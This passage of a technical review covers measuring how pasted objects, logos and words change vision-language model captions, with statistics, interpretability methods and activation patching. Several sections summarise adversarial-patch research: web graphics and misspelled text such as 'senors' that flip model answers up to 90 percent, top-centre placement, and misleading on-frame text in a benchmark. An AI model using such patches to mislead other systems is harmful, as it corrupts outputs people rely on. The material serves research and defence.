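| Concept | Displacement for each of ten exemplars (points) | Mean | Median | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 to 8.6 |
| Clock | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 53 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −4 to 19 |

Suppose patches of dogs and patches of clocks change captions by a similar amount on average. Every dog has some effect, but nine of the ten clocks do almost nothing, and the tenth, perhaps a novelty clock shaped like a cat, accounts for most of the clock average. It would be wrong to conclude that clocks change captions as much as dogs do. The study should report each concept's mean with its interval and list the exemplars, so that readers can find the unusual clock.

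The interval for a concept's score doesn't show how certain its rank is, because rank also depends on the other concepts' scores. The experimenter can estimate this uncertainty by resampling whole exemplars and whole photographs a thousand times and recalculating the entire ranking each time. If a concept in third place ranks anywhere from first to fifteenth in 95 percent of the repetitions, the data support only the claim that it is among the top fifteen. The order of concepts by mention rate can also change with patch size, so the ranking at each size belongs next to the overall one.

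### Why the top of a long list is overestimated

If 100 concepts all have a true displacement of 5 points, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points, the highest measured score will typically be about 12.5 points, which is 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The experimenter would report one concept as the strongest, with an effect two and a half times its true size, although all the concepts are equally strong.

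The same thing happens, less severely, when the concepts do differ. If the true effects and the errors both follow bell curves, the best guess at a concept's true effect is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (measured effect − m)

where m is the average effect in the bank, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and σ is the standard error of one measurement. With m = 5 and τ = σ = 3, the top concept out of 100 will measure about 15.6 points, but its true effect is likely to be about 10.3. Half of its lead over the average is luck.

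Measuring the leading concepts again on photographs that weren't used to choose them gives an unbiased estimate of their average effect, because the luck that helped them rank highly doesn't carry over. The new average will usually be lower, but that doesn't mean the first result failed to replicate. For example, an experimenter could use 200 captions for each of 100 concepts, then 1,000 captions for each of the top ten. Including a few concepts from the middle of the list in the second round shows whether the first round could distinguish them from the leaders.

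Testing a claim about a concept requires new exemplars as well as new photographs. The cat-shaped clock would disrupt captions of new photographs just as well, so the second round would confirm the mistaken claim about clocks if it reused the same clock. New photographs are enough if the claim is about one particular picture, such as a company's logo.

### Mention effect, displacement and what people mention

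A caption can mention the inserted object without dropping anything else, or drop something without correctly naming the inserted object. Mention effect and displacement can therefore rank the same concepts differently, as in these invented results.

| Concept | Mention effect, model (points) | Mention effect, people (points) | Concept-specific displacement, model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 64 | 88 | 7.5 |
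| Suitcase | 58 | 60 | 1 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 35 | −2 |
| Ferret | 12 | 70 | 8 |

The ferret ranks last by mention effect and first by displacement. The model builds the sentence around the animal but labels it a cat. The suitcase usually appears in a closing phrase, such as "with a suitcase next to it", and hardly displaces the main object. The traffic light displaces less than a typical object does, so its displacement is negative. This may be because it makes the caption more likely to describe a street scene and mention the bus in it.

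The displacement column is the better ranking for finding which things take over a caption, and the mention effect column is better for finding which things the model reports. To combine them, it is better to plot one against the other than to add them, since a sum would rank the ferret last and hide the fact that it displaces the main object most.

The column for people gives a baseline for the model's results. A large mention effect may only mean that the model does what people do, since most people would mention a dog in a kitchen. The ferret is interesting because people name it far more often than the model does. To get this baseline, the experimenter asks people to caption the same composites under the same instruction. Different people should caption the versions with and without the patch, since someone who has seen both will know what changed. Murlidaran and Eckstein used human captions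 in a similar way to find out whether a black window hid information or only confused the model.

Existing human captions can only partly replace the new ones. COCO has captions for its untouched photographs, but its captioners had instructions to describe all the important parts of the scene. Next to those captions, a model that has to write one short sentence would seem to ignore things simply because its task was different.

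### A search through 87,000 web graphics

Ranking a list of a hundred concepts will miss any that nobody thought to include. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues at Boston University instead started from pictures on the web and searched for pasted graphics and words that make a model choose a wrong class (*Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, 2025). The models picked answers from a list rather than writing captions, so the study is evidence of what models associate with a graphic, not of how they would describe it.

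The researchers took candidate patches from CC12M, a large collection of web images with accompanying text. Web images are a good source of patches because companies often publish their logos as separate images. The researchers used CLIP to compare the images with broad descriptions such as "a photo of a graphic" and kept the best-matching 1 percent. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, fewer than 2 percent were irrelevant. They then used text-recognition software to help sort the candidates into three types: text, graphics that contain text, and graphics without text. They discarded any text that spelled out a class name, because earlier studies had already shown that writing "cat" on a picture of a dog can change a model's answer. This left about 87,000 candidates.

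The five tasks were to identify a person's gender, a person's age group, whether someone is smiling, an aircraft's type, and the country shown in a photograph. For each class, such as "smiling", the researchers pasted every candidate at a random position into photographs of the other classes, using only ten photographs per class. A candidate's score was the share of these photographs that the model assigned to the target class. The researchers kept the highest-scoring candidates of each type and then searched for the most effective position for each, because trying every position for all 87,000 candidates would have taken many times more computation.

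The final measure tries to exclude the effect of hiding part of the photograph. The researchers masked the area that the patch would cover and discarded the photograph if the model no longer gave the right answer. With N photographs left, the success rate is

(1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ ⊕ a) = c* and f(xᵢ masked) = c ]

where f is the model's answer, a is the patch, c is the right class, c* is the target class, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true. This filter resembles the grey-square control. It doesn't test for the effect of hard edges or foreign textures, though the search partly makes up for this, because every candidate has those and the ranking favours the few that push the model towards one particular class.

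The success rates come from a separate set of photographs, which matters in a search this large. In a task with two answers, such as smiling or frowning, the search scored each candidate on only ten photographs. A patch that changes the answer half of the time would change all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. If all 87,000 candidates were like this, about 85 would get a perfect score by luck. Qraitem and colleagues found that the success rate levels off quickly as the number of photographs grows, and conclude that a small sample is enough. It does seem enough to find strong patches, but not to rank them.

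### Text, graphics with text, and graphics alone

Success rates reached 90 percent. Text was the most effective type of patch, followed by graphics with text and then graphics alone. CLIP was the most susceptible of the three kinds of model. SigLIP, which is trained on images and captions with a different objective, and LLaVA, which passes image features to a language model, were both moderately less susceptible, to about the same degree. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that LLaVA benefits from further training on a smaller, curated dataset such as COCO, which probably contains few logos. LLaVA's results are the most relevant here because it is the closest of the three to a captioner, but it too only chose a class.

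The successful patches seem to exploit associations that the models learned. Brown logos pushed models towards "brown hair", red-and-white designs towards "Japan", medical symbols towards "senior", and the logo of a "Happy Bakery & Cafe" towards "smiling". The text patches were often close misspellings, such as "senors" for "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". Patches that worked on one model kept up to 90 percent of their effect on another, which suggests that the models learned many of the same associations from similar web data. Qraitem and colleagues also mention an older finding that ImageNet classifiers associate Chinese characters with the class "carton" because the two often appear together in the training photographs.

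A captioning experiment could easily miss such associations. If a red-and-white logo makes a captioner write "a street in Japan", the mention effect of "logo" is zero, and displacement may be zero too. To find these changes, the experimenter has to compare how often every word appears with and without the patch. This produces a long list of words, and the top word needs a second measurement for the same reason as the top concept.

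Some associations may disappear when the model describes the patch. Qraitem and colleagues used the prompt to tell the models about the pasted graphic or text, or asked LLaVA to describe any such additions itself. This lowered success rates by up to 15 percent, and least for graphics without text. A logo might therefore influence the rest of a caption less when the caption identifies it as a logo than when the caption ignores it. The experimenter can check by comparing the two groups of captions, although they may also differ in other ways.

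The order of the three types also depends on the task. *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on Flickr30K in which a model has to retrieve the caption that matches an image. Graphics with text succeeded 83.4 percent of the time, graphics alone 63.8 percent and text 63.4 percent. Text, which ranked first for class choices, was nearly tied with graphics alone for last place here. This test is the closest the study comes to captioning, and the supplement gives only these three figures for it, but they are a good reason not to assume that the ranking for class choices holds for free captions.

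### Size and position in the web graphics study

The study fixed each patch at "a tenth" of the image size. The supplement calls this setting a shrink factor of 10 and tests factors up to 40, but doesn't specify whether the factor divides the width or the area.

Weak evidence suggests that the factor divides the image's area rather than its width. In an image 224 pixels wide, a factor of 40 gives a patch 35 pixels wide if it divides the area, but only 6 if it divides the width. Nobody could read a word 6 pixels wide, yet text remained the most effective type of patch as the patches shrank. A reproduction should still test both sizes.

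All three types had less effect as the patches became smaller or more transparent, and the effect of graphics without text fell fastest. A ranking made with small patches would therefore favour text even more.

Patches at the top centre worked best, and text there reached a success rate of up to 70 percent. Graphics without text were less effective overall, and their position mattered less. Qraitem and colleagues think the top centre works best because headlines, labels and watermarks often appear near the top of web images. This fits with Rizzoli and colleagues' finding that position effects differ between tasks. When ranking concepts, averaging over positions is better than using each concept's best position, because choosing the best position is another way of selecting lucky results.

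### Words as patches

Pasting the word "dog" into a photo of a kitchen can have three results. The captioner may write "a kitchen with the word dog on the wall", which is correct. It may write "a dog in a kitchen", which mistakes the word for a real dog. Or it may not mention the word. A simple mention rate counts the first two results equally, so a word could rank first only because the model reads text well. Words and pictures should have separate rankings, and a judge should record which of the three results occurred.

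*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests how newer models respond when writing contradicts a picture. Its benchmark, VisualTextTrap, has 6,057 samples made from videos with multiple-choice questions. Some samples have a line of text on every frame that contradicts the video, while others have text that agrees with it or no text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the misleading lines, and people checked them. In one example, a person is securing wooden beams while the text describes someone cutting metal, and the model chooses the answer about cutting metal. Qi and colleagues report the same kind of error across a range of models and in questions about timing, actions, objects and positions.

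The benchmark's main score is the share of questions with contradictory text that the model still answers correctly. The questions with no text show which mistakes the model makes anyway, so that they aren't attributed to the text. The questions with agreeing text expose a model that scores well by rejecting whatever the text states. A captioning experiment can copy all three conditions by adding "cat", "dog" or nothing to a photograph of a dog. It also needs an unrelated control word spelled very differently from both, since the web study found that near misses like "senors" can work as well.

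Qi and colleagues also rate each contradiction from 1, for text that is only loosely related to the scene, to 5, for a direct reversal. They then average the ratings of the samples where the model followed the text:

index = Σ (conflict rating × fooled) / Σ fooled

where "fooled" is 1 if the model chose the answer that the text suggests and 0 otherwise. If text fooled a model in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 of 100 samples at the five levels, the index would be 550/150 = 3.7. A model that fell for the text equally often at every level would have an index of 3, whether that happened in 1 percent of samples or in 90. The index therefore shows what kind of contradiction a model falls for, and has to appear next to a measure of how often it does so.

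The effect on free captions could be smaller. The benchmark offers four answers, one of which repeats the false claim written in the image, whereas a captioner has no list to choose from and can report that the image contains writing.

Many logos combine both kinds of patch because they include the company's name. In the web study, graphics with text changed class choices more effectively than graphics without it, which suggests that the lettering accounts for some of a logo's effect. It would be sensible to test each logo with and without its lettering, as in the fire engine example, and to rank the two versions as separate patches. If a captioner names the company only when the name is legible, it is reading the text rather than recognising the logo.

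### How well the object fits the scene

A model may caption a stove in a kitchen very differently from a stove on a beach, even though the concept is the same. *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that vision-language models recognise objects less well in unexpected scenes and report expected objects that aren't there. Vilas and colleagues instead measured how much of a scene a model can infer from one object.

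The experiment used 2,392 pairs of an object and its scene from 1,004 images of eight kinds of scene, including kitchens, bedrooms, coasts and forests. Two models, LLaVA 1.5 13B and InternVL3.5 14B, received each image either whole or with everything except the object replaced by grey. The models then chose the scene, indoor or outdoor, and the object from lists. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

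| Question | LLaVA, whole image (%) | LLaVA, object only (%) | InternVL, whole image (%) | InternVL, object only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of eight scenes? | 96.2 | 58.6 | 97.0 | 53.4 |
| Which of eight objects? | 62 | 71 | 91 | 76 |

Guessing would give 12.5 percent in every cell. LLaVA also correctly told indoor from outdoor scenes by the object alone 93.8 percent of the time, and InternVL did so 85.0 percent of the time. Many of the wrong scenes were reasonable for the object. Both models scored about 85 percent when any scene in which the object appears in the dataset counted as correct.

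Two properties describe how closely an object belongs to a scene. Frequency is P(object | scene), such as the share of kitchens that contain a stove. Specificity is P(scene | object), such as the share of images with a stove that show kitchens. Chairs are frequent in kitchens but not specific to them. Vilas and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the models' answers and found that specificity best predicted the choice of scene. Increasing specificity by one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer in both models. Frequency and size also helped, and size mattered most for telling indoors from outdoors.

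A pasted stove might therefore change the setting in a caption as well as adding a stove. This could happen even if the model misidentifies the object, since LLaVA still chose the right scene in 41.8 percent of such cases and InternVL in 31.0 percent. To detect this, an experimenter has to count words for places too. The test probably overstates the effect on captions, because the background was masked and the prompt mentioned the masking. In a photograph of a beach, the sand and sea would suggest a different setting from the stove.

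In the last row of the table, LLaVA named the object less often with the background than without it, and InternVL named it more often. All of these objects belonged in their scenes, so the test didn't cover misplaced objects. But a model that relies on the background to identify objects may do worse when the background is wrong, and its ranking would then partly reflect which concepts happened to suit the chosen photographs.

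The experimenter can estimate frequency and specificity for each concept and type of scene from a large labelled dataset, as Vilas and colleagues did with ADE20K, and then rank concepts separately for photographs where they fit well and badly. It is hard to predict whether a concept will affect captions more where it fits or where it doesn't, because a stove on a beach is harder to recognise but more worth mentioning once recognised. If people in the human baseline mention the stove on the beach more often than the stove in the kitchen, and the model does the reverse, the model probably has trouble recognising the stove on the beach.

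### Agents that design their own experiments

All of these rankings start from patches prepared in advance. An agent, a language model that can plan steps and use tools, could instead design each new patch based on the results of the last one. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent of this kind for studying image classifiers and encoders.

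MAIA uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write short Python programs that run experiments. The programs can find the 15 ImageNet pictures that most strongly activate a part of the network being studied, generate new pictures from a written description, and edit existing ones. They can also have a separate copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, describe the pictures. The agent examines the results, revises its hypothesis and writes the next program. To test whether one unit responded to bow ties, it generated a bow tie on a pet and another on a child. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to a horse.

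To check MAIA's conclusions, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units that respond to known concepts. People judged which descriptions of the units better matched those concepts. They preferred MAIA's descriptions in 73 percent of comparisons with MILAN, an older method that only describes the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. Human experts had also investigated a quarter of the units, and for those, people preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' in 53 percent of cases.

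MAIA also helped make a dog-breed classifier less reliant on backgrounds. The classifier had learned four breeds from pictures in which each breed tended to appear against its own kind of background, and the researchers tested it on pictures with the backgrounds switched. MAIA examined 50 of the network's units and chose 22 that seemed to respond to the breed regardless of background. A new classifier that used only these units was right 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network and 75.7 percent for a classifier that used 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method.

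Rott Shaham and colleagues write that MAIA still needs human supervision. It tends to look for evidence that supports its hypothesis and to draw conclusions from a few pictures. Its editing tool sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much of the picture. MAIA did better with a stronger image generator, so its tools seem to have limited its performance.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first weakness with an agent called SAIA. SAIA works much like MAIA until it reaches a conclusion, such as that a model recognises teddy bears better in educational settings. A separate language model then writes descriptions of new pictures of teddy bears, some in such settings and some not, and an image generator makes the pictures. If the two groups don't get clearly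 different scores, the agent returns to its experiments. In this example, it found that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest. Runs were limited to ten rounds, and most ended after two to four.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted habits, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score unless the bird is on a beach. When the habit was strong, a language model that was given the planted habit chose SAIA's description over those of its rivals, including MAIA, only about 60 percent of the time. SAIA did much better than MAIA when a model required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, but there were only five such models. SAIA found both attributes in four of them, and MAIA found both in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in 20 percent of models, probably because it stopped after finding one.

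SAIA also found that CLIP's score for "scientist" was higher in traditional laboratories and its score for "teacher" was higher in classrooms. A captioner with a similar encoder might call a person a scientist if someone pastes laboratory glassware beside them. Counting mentions of "glassware" in the captions would also miss this change.

Researchers have begun to use such agents routinely. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to name the visual concepts that a model has learned, and makes it conclude after 25 rounds. The paper prompts the agent to run small experiments with one to three pictures or edits at a time. This saves computation but does not prevent the agent from drawing conclusions from small samples.

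An agent that probes captioning models would need one tool that pastes a patch at a given size and position, which avoids the faulty edits, and another that returns the mention effect and displacement over a fixed set of photographs. The agent could suggest useful additions to the concept bank. But if it tries fifty patches and reports the best one, that patch may have scored highest partly by chance. The agent should therefore log every attempt, and the concepts it selects should go through the same test as any other concept, on new photographs and new exemplars.

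The planted habits are worth copying too. An experimenter could, for example, alter a captioner's output to drop the main object from 20 percent of the captions for photographs that contain a clock, then run the whole ranking, with or without an agent. If clocks don't rank near the top, the experiment has too few photographs or exemplars to detect an effect of that size.

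## Tracing an inserted concept inside the model

In the invented ranking of concepts, people named the ferret far more often than the model did. There are at least three possible reasons, and the caption could be the same in each case. The encoder may turn the ferret's pixels into vectors that are hard to tell from a cat's. The vectors may identify the ferret well, but the decoder may output a word that is more likely in a kitchen. Or the instruction may steer the model towards other things, as when Shin's models counted ribs and left out a yellow star.

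Tracing an inserted concept requires access to the model's internal values. Open models such as Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA provide these, but outside researchers can't get them for GPT-6 Astra or Claude. With access, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that tries, for example, to tell ferrets from cats using only the image tokens. If the probe succeeds, the image tokens contain the information, but the decoder may still ignore it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it.

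### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs two pictures that differ in one concept. For a captioner, the experiment could run like this:

1. Paste a dog into a photograph of a kitchen, and paste a cat into a second copy at the same size and position. Use rectangular patches, so that both hide the same pixels and have the same outline.
2. Run the model on the dog picture and save the vector at every token position after every layer.
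3. Run the model on the cat picture with the same instruction and a fixed start to the caption, such as "a kitchen with a". Record the probability that the next word is "dog".
4. Repeat the cat run, but at one layer overwrite the vectors at some positions with those saved from the dog run. The later layers then compute as usual.
5. Record the probability of "dog" again, and repeat for other layers and positions.

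The usual measure is the restoration score:

restoration = (p_copied − p_cat) / (p_dog − p_cat)

Each p is the probability of "dog" in one of three runs: the cat run with copied vectors, the plain cat run and the dog run. Suppose it is 0.60 in the dog run and 0.02 in the plain cat run. If copying the vectors of the image tokens under the patch at layer 10 raises the cat run's probability to 0.45, the score is (0.45 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 0.74. If copying them at layer 30 raises it only to 0.05, the score is 0.05. The caption would then depend on those tokens at layer 10 but hardly at all at layer 30, because by then the decoder has already taken the relevant information from them.

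Names such as "fire engine" take more than one token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read values from bar charts, scores a multi-token answer by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. It then replaces the single probability in the formula with the difference between the sums for the two possible answers.

### Random noise and pairs that differ in meaning

In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to the version of BLIP that answers questions, in which a question encoder reads the image vectors and passes its results to an answer decoder. They used noise instead of a second picture, multiplying all 577 image vectors by random numbers, which made the answer wrong. They then restored one internal vector at a time from the undamaged run.

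The questions asked for the colour of something in a COCO photograph, and BLIP answered 80 percent of them correctly. On average over 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three decoder layers mattered much. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the question without the image until the end, or that the last layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones. The amount of noise also affected the results in ways they couldn't explain.

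A more basic problem with noise is that it produces vectors no photograph would, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman, Palit and colleagues, 2024) replaces the noise with a second meaningful picture. Its method, NOTICE, pairs photographs whose labels differ in one element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Other pairs differ in the state of an object or in a facial expression. BLIP and LLaVA-1.5 then chose between two answers, such as "happy" or "angry", rather than writing captions.

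With these pairs, the middle layers of both models mattered, whereas with noise only the last layers seemed to matter. Golovanesky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because studies of text-only models also point to the middle layers, but this reason holds only if the two kinds of model work alike. A further test, in which Stable Diffusion repainted one element of a photograph, gives better evidence because these pairs produced results in BLIP much like those from the natural pairs.

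Each natural pair consists of two different photographs, so the grass differs as well as the animal. Golovanesky and colleagues expect this to matter little because image encoders recognise objects against varied backgrounds. Using two patches in one photograph avoids this background difference.

NOTICE also traced effects to individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each compute their own weights. Three heads in BLIP had unusually large effects across the tasks:

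- A head in layer 3 linked a word to the matching region of the image. For "anger" it weighted the mouth.
- A head in layer 5 mostly did the reverse, shifting weight away from the object in question.
- A head in layer 0 took weight off a few uninformative squares that otherwise receive a great deal of it.

In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both images and text did only the last of these jobs. Golovanesky and colleagues infer that such heads don't connect words to image regions in LLaVA. But they examined the attention weights at the marker that opens the model's answer, before it had named anything. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) reports that in free descriptions, the tokens that name an object do put high weight on its region. The paper mainly studies InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, and repeats the analysis on LLaVA-1.5. For a captioner, it therefore makes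 sense to examine the heads at the point where the model writes "dog".

### Two routes from the picture to the words

A language model can get information about a patch directly from the image tokens or through the instruction tokens, which collect it first. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) call these the direct and text-mediated pathways. They studied Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 using paired pictures and the restoration score above.

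In one test, they copied the vectors at the question's tokens from the run on the second picture into the run on the first, at every layer. The question's tokens then carried information about the second picture while the image tokens carried information about the first, so the answer showed which set of tokens the model relied on. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

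| Question | Pictures | Answers that followed the image tokens (%) | Answers that followed the question's tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | Drawn shapes | 100 | 0 |
| What is the object? | Photographs | 97 | 3 |
| Where is it relative to another object? | Drawn shapes | 2 | 98 |
| Where is it relative to another object? | Photographs | 9 | 91 |
| Where is it in the image? | Drawn shapes | 100 | 0 |
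| Where is it in the image? | Photographs | 10 | 90 |

A caption such as "a dog next to a table" names objects and a relation between them, so the model may use both routes in one sentence. When the prompt listed the possible answers, much of the information about the object's identity moved to the question's tokens. NOTICE listed two answers in every question, so its results may partly reflect that format. Salazar and colleagues name captioning among the tasks they didn't test.

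They also show that blocking a route can mislead, because the model may manage without a route it normally uses. Preventing the last token from reading the image tokens hardly changed accuracy on any task, even naming objects, where the model normally uses that route, because the question's tokens carried enough information for the model to answer. In another test, the model received pure noise as its picture, along with the question's vectors from a run on the real photograph, and still named 82 percent of the objects correctly. Copying between paired pictures shows whether the model normally uses a route.

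Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2 to describe 80 COCO photographs and blocked the words it wrote from reading the image tokens. The descriptions still named many of the same objects, with an F1 score of 0.4 against the original descriptions. F1 combines the share of original objects that survive with the share of named objects that were in the original. The practical maximum was about 0.8, because the judge model didn't match objects perfectly. When the researchers instead blocked the instruction's tokens from reading the image, the score fell to zero. The tokens of the instruction "describe the image" evidently collect a summary of the picture, which the model can use when it writes a free description. Because this was a blocking experiment, it doesn't show how much the model draws on that summary when nothing is blocked.

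*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing a small patch. The researchers chose COCO photographs with an object covering roughly 2 to 4 percent of the image. They replaced some of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens with an average vector and checked whether the model still named the object. The table shows how often the replacement removed a correct answer.

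| Image tokens replaced | Average number of tokens | Lost from free descriptions (%) | Lost from yes-or-no answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 |
| Also those next to it | 33.4 | 72 | 51 |
| Also those two steps away | 60 | 77 | 64 |

Information about an object is concentrated around its position, but the encoder spreads some of it to neighbouring tokens. In the dog and cat experiment, copying only the tokens under the patch would leave traces of the cat in the ring around it and make the score too low, so it is better to copy that ring as well. Neo and colleagues found that descriptions lost the object more often than yes-or-no answers did, perhaps because a description can leave it out. They also looked for the object's exact name, so a synonym would have counted as a loss.

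### Recognised by the encoder but missing from the answer

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ask in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* why a model shown a picture of a blue banana may call the banana yellow. They tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on 493 pictures of objects with altered colours.

A probe could tell the colours apart from an early layer onwards, and it did almost equally well whether the model's final answer was right or wrong. The internal vectors for the blue banana also differed from those for a yellow one by about the same amount in both cases. So when the models answered "yellow", the information about blue was usually present, but a learned expectation about bananas outweighed it. In the same way, a model could encode the ferret but still describe it as a cat. But colour is a simple property,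 and the question was directly about it. A ferret 50 pixels wide could still be too small for the encoder to pick up.

The researchers then copied vectors from the yellow banana's run into the blue banana's run, at the layer around which the pictured colour overtakes the expected one. Copying the vectors at all positions changed 60 to 84 percent of answers from blue to yellow. They present this as proof that the layer causes the answer, but the result is close to automatic because the later layers compute everything from the vectors they receive. Replacing all of these vectors makes the model continue as if it had been shown the yellow banana.

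Copying only the image token positions changed 51 to 84 percent of answers, depending on the model, while copying only the text token positions changed at most 2 percent. This fits the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects.

Copying only the last token's vector changed at most 1 percent of answers, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take to mean that the standard method for text-only models fails here. The layer may matter more than the position. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) edited part of an image so that a model's verdict on it changed, then copied internal vectors at different layers. Copying the image tokens over the edited region worked in early layers and lost its effect with depth, while copying the last token worked only in late layers, after the information had reached it. An experimenter who tests only one layer could therefore miss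 a patch's effect completely.

### Testing whether the instruction is responsible

To test the effect of the instruction, the experimenter keeps the picture fixed and changes the wording of the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses this design with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt asks for the colour in the picture and the other asks for the usual colour. The researchers copy the last token's vector between the two runs.

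In many models the image tokens come before the instruction, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The instruction in these models can't change the vectors at the image tokens, so its wording can't cause the patch to be lost there. It can only affect what later tokens take from those vectors.

For Shin's X-rays, an experimenter with an open-weight model could run the same image with the counting instruction and with the open-ended one, forcing both answers to start with the same words, such as "The image also shows a". Copying the last token's vector from the open-ended run into the counting run, one layer at a time, would show at which layer the difference between the instructions reaches the token that predicts the next word. If the model names the star in both runs after the forced words, it still detected the star under the counting instruction but didn't mention it unprompted.

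### Adding a concept without changing a pixel

All these tests change the picture or the prompt. *Did I See It or Think It?* instead adds a concept directly to the internal vectors while the model describes an unchanged photograph. The study mainly examines whether models can tell such "thoughts" from the content of a picture, and it ends with a captioning test on Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers represented each concept as a direction, in two versions. For the text version, they took the vector at the end of the request "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words. For the visual version, they averaged the vectors at the image tokens for a generated picture of the concept and subtracted the average over 150 concepts. They then added the direction to a token's vector h:

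h ← h + α ‖h‖ v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length one, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original.

The captioning test used 108 COCO photographs from 36 categories, with the main object covering 25 to 70 percent of the frame. The researchers added a concept absent from the photograph either at the answer tokens, including each word as the model wrote it, or at all 256 image tokens. When they added it at the answer tokens, the concept appeared in 5 percent of captions at α = 0.2 and 42 percent at α = 0.4. When they added its visual version at the image tokens, the concept appeared in 87 percent of captions at α = 0.2. It never appeared with the random and unrelated controls.

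The yes-or-no answers, by contrast, shifted about as much with the controls as with the concept, so the direct question alone would have shown no effect specific to the concept. The model still said yes for 96 percent of the objects that were present, so it hadn't stopped answering sensibly.

The results at the answer tokens may partly reflect a preference for a word. Adding the direction for "pizza" while the model was writing could make it write "pizza" without changing how it represents the photograph. This objection applies less to adding the visual version to the image tokens, because that changes only the tokens that stand for the picture. Other tests in the study support this reading. When the researchers gave Gemma a plain grey picture and added a concept's visual direction to the image tokens at layer 21, it reported the concept as the main visible object in almost half of the trials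 and almost never said that someone had planted a thought.

In those tests, adding the visual version to the image tokens worked from layer 5 to layer 21 of 62, but not directly before the first layer or at layers 29 and 37. In a separate test, the researchers swapped a photograph's image tokens for those of a grey picture from a given layer onwards, and found that the needed information passed from the photograph's image tokens to the text tokens between layers 15 and 25. Activation patching on a pasted dog's image tokens in Gemma would therefore probably stop having an effect at around the same depth. Text directions had no specific effect at the image tokens at any layer or strength the researchers tried, so a concept doesn't have one direction that works everywhere in the model.

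The captioning test used one model and only concrete nouns, with captions of up to 40 tokens. It counted mentions of the added concept but not captions that left out the photograph's own object, so it measures something like a mention effect but not displacement.

### Comparing the two kinds of insertion

Pasting a dog into the pixels lets the whole model work as it normally does, but the patch hides part of the image and adds edges, so the experiment needs control patches. Adding "dog" to the internal vectors avoids these problems, but it skips the encoder and may produce vectors that no picture could.

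The 87 percent is also not comparable with a mention effect from a patch, because the researchers changed all 256 image tokens, while a dog 160 pixels wide in an 896-pixel image touches only 9 to 16 of them. A fairer comparison would add the concept only at the tokens the patch would cover and the ring of tokens around them.

The strength of the inserted concept also needs a natural scale. The experimenter can paste several dogs into half of the photographs, paste unrelated objects into the same places, and average the difference between the resulting image tokens. Adding this average to the image tokens of the other photographs inserts the dog concept about as strongly as pasting in a dog does. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues similarly built directions from pairs of pictures, using 200 pictures to find the direction and 293 others to test it. Adding the direction improved answers about colour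 by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models.

Running both experiments on the same photographs could then give four results:

| Pasted dog named? | Internal dog named? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The encoder recognises the dog, and the decoder uses it |
| No | Yes | The encoder misses the dog at this size or place, or the addition is stronger than any real dog |
| Yes | No | The direction or layer is wrong, or the model uses something else in the patch, such as lettering |
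| No | No | The decoder or the instruction favours other content, or both versions of the dog are poor |

The second row is the most useful for the ferret, but also the easiest to get wrong, because a strong enough addition will put almost any concept into a caption. The experimenter should try several strengths and look for one at which the captions leave out an unrelated concept but still mention the photograph's own objects. It also helps to caption the ferret picture alone at its final size, to check that the encoder can recognise it.

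Adding a concept inside the model can also check the estimate of displacement. In the invented example, pasting in a dog lowered mentions of the main object by 20 points. Based on the control patches, 7 of those points came from hiding and texture, and the other 13 came from adding an object, in this case a dog. A dog added inside the model hides nothing, so if its strength is set to make the model mention it as often as the pasted dog, it should lower mentions of the main object by about 13 points. If it lowers them by only 2, either the control patches underestimate the effect of hiding things, or the dog displaces other objects mainly when it covers part of them.
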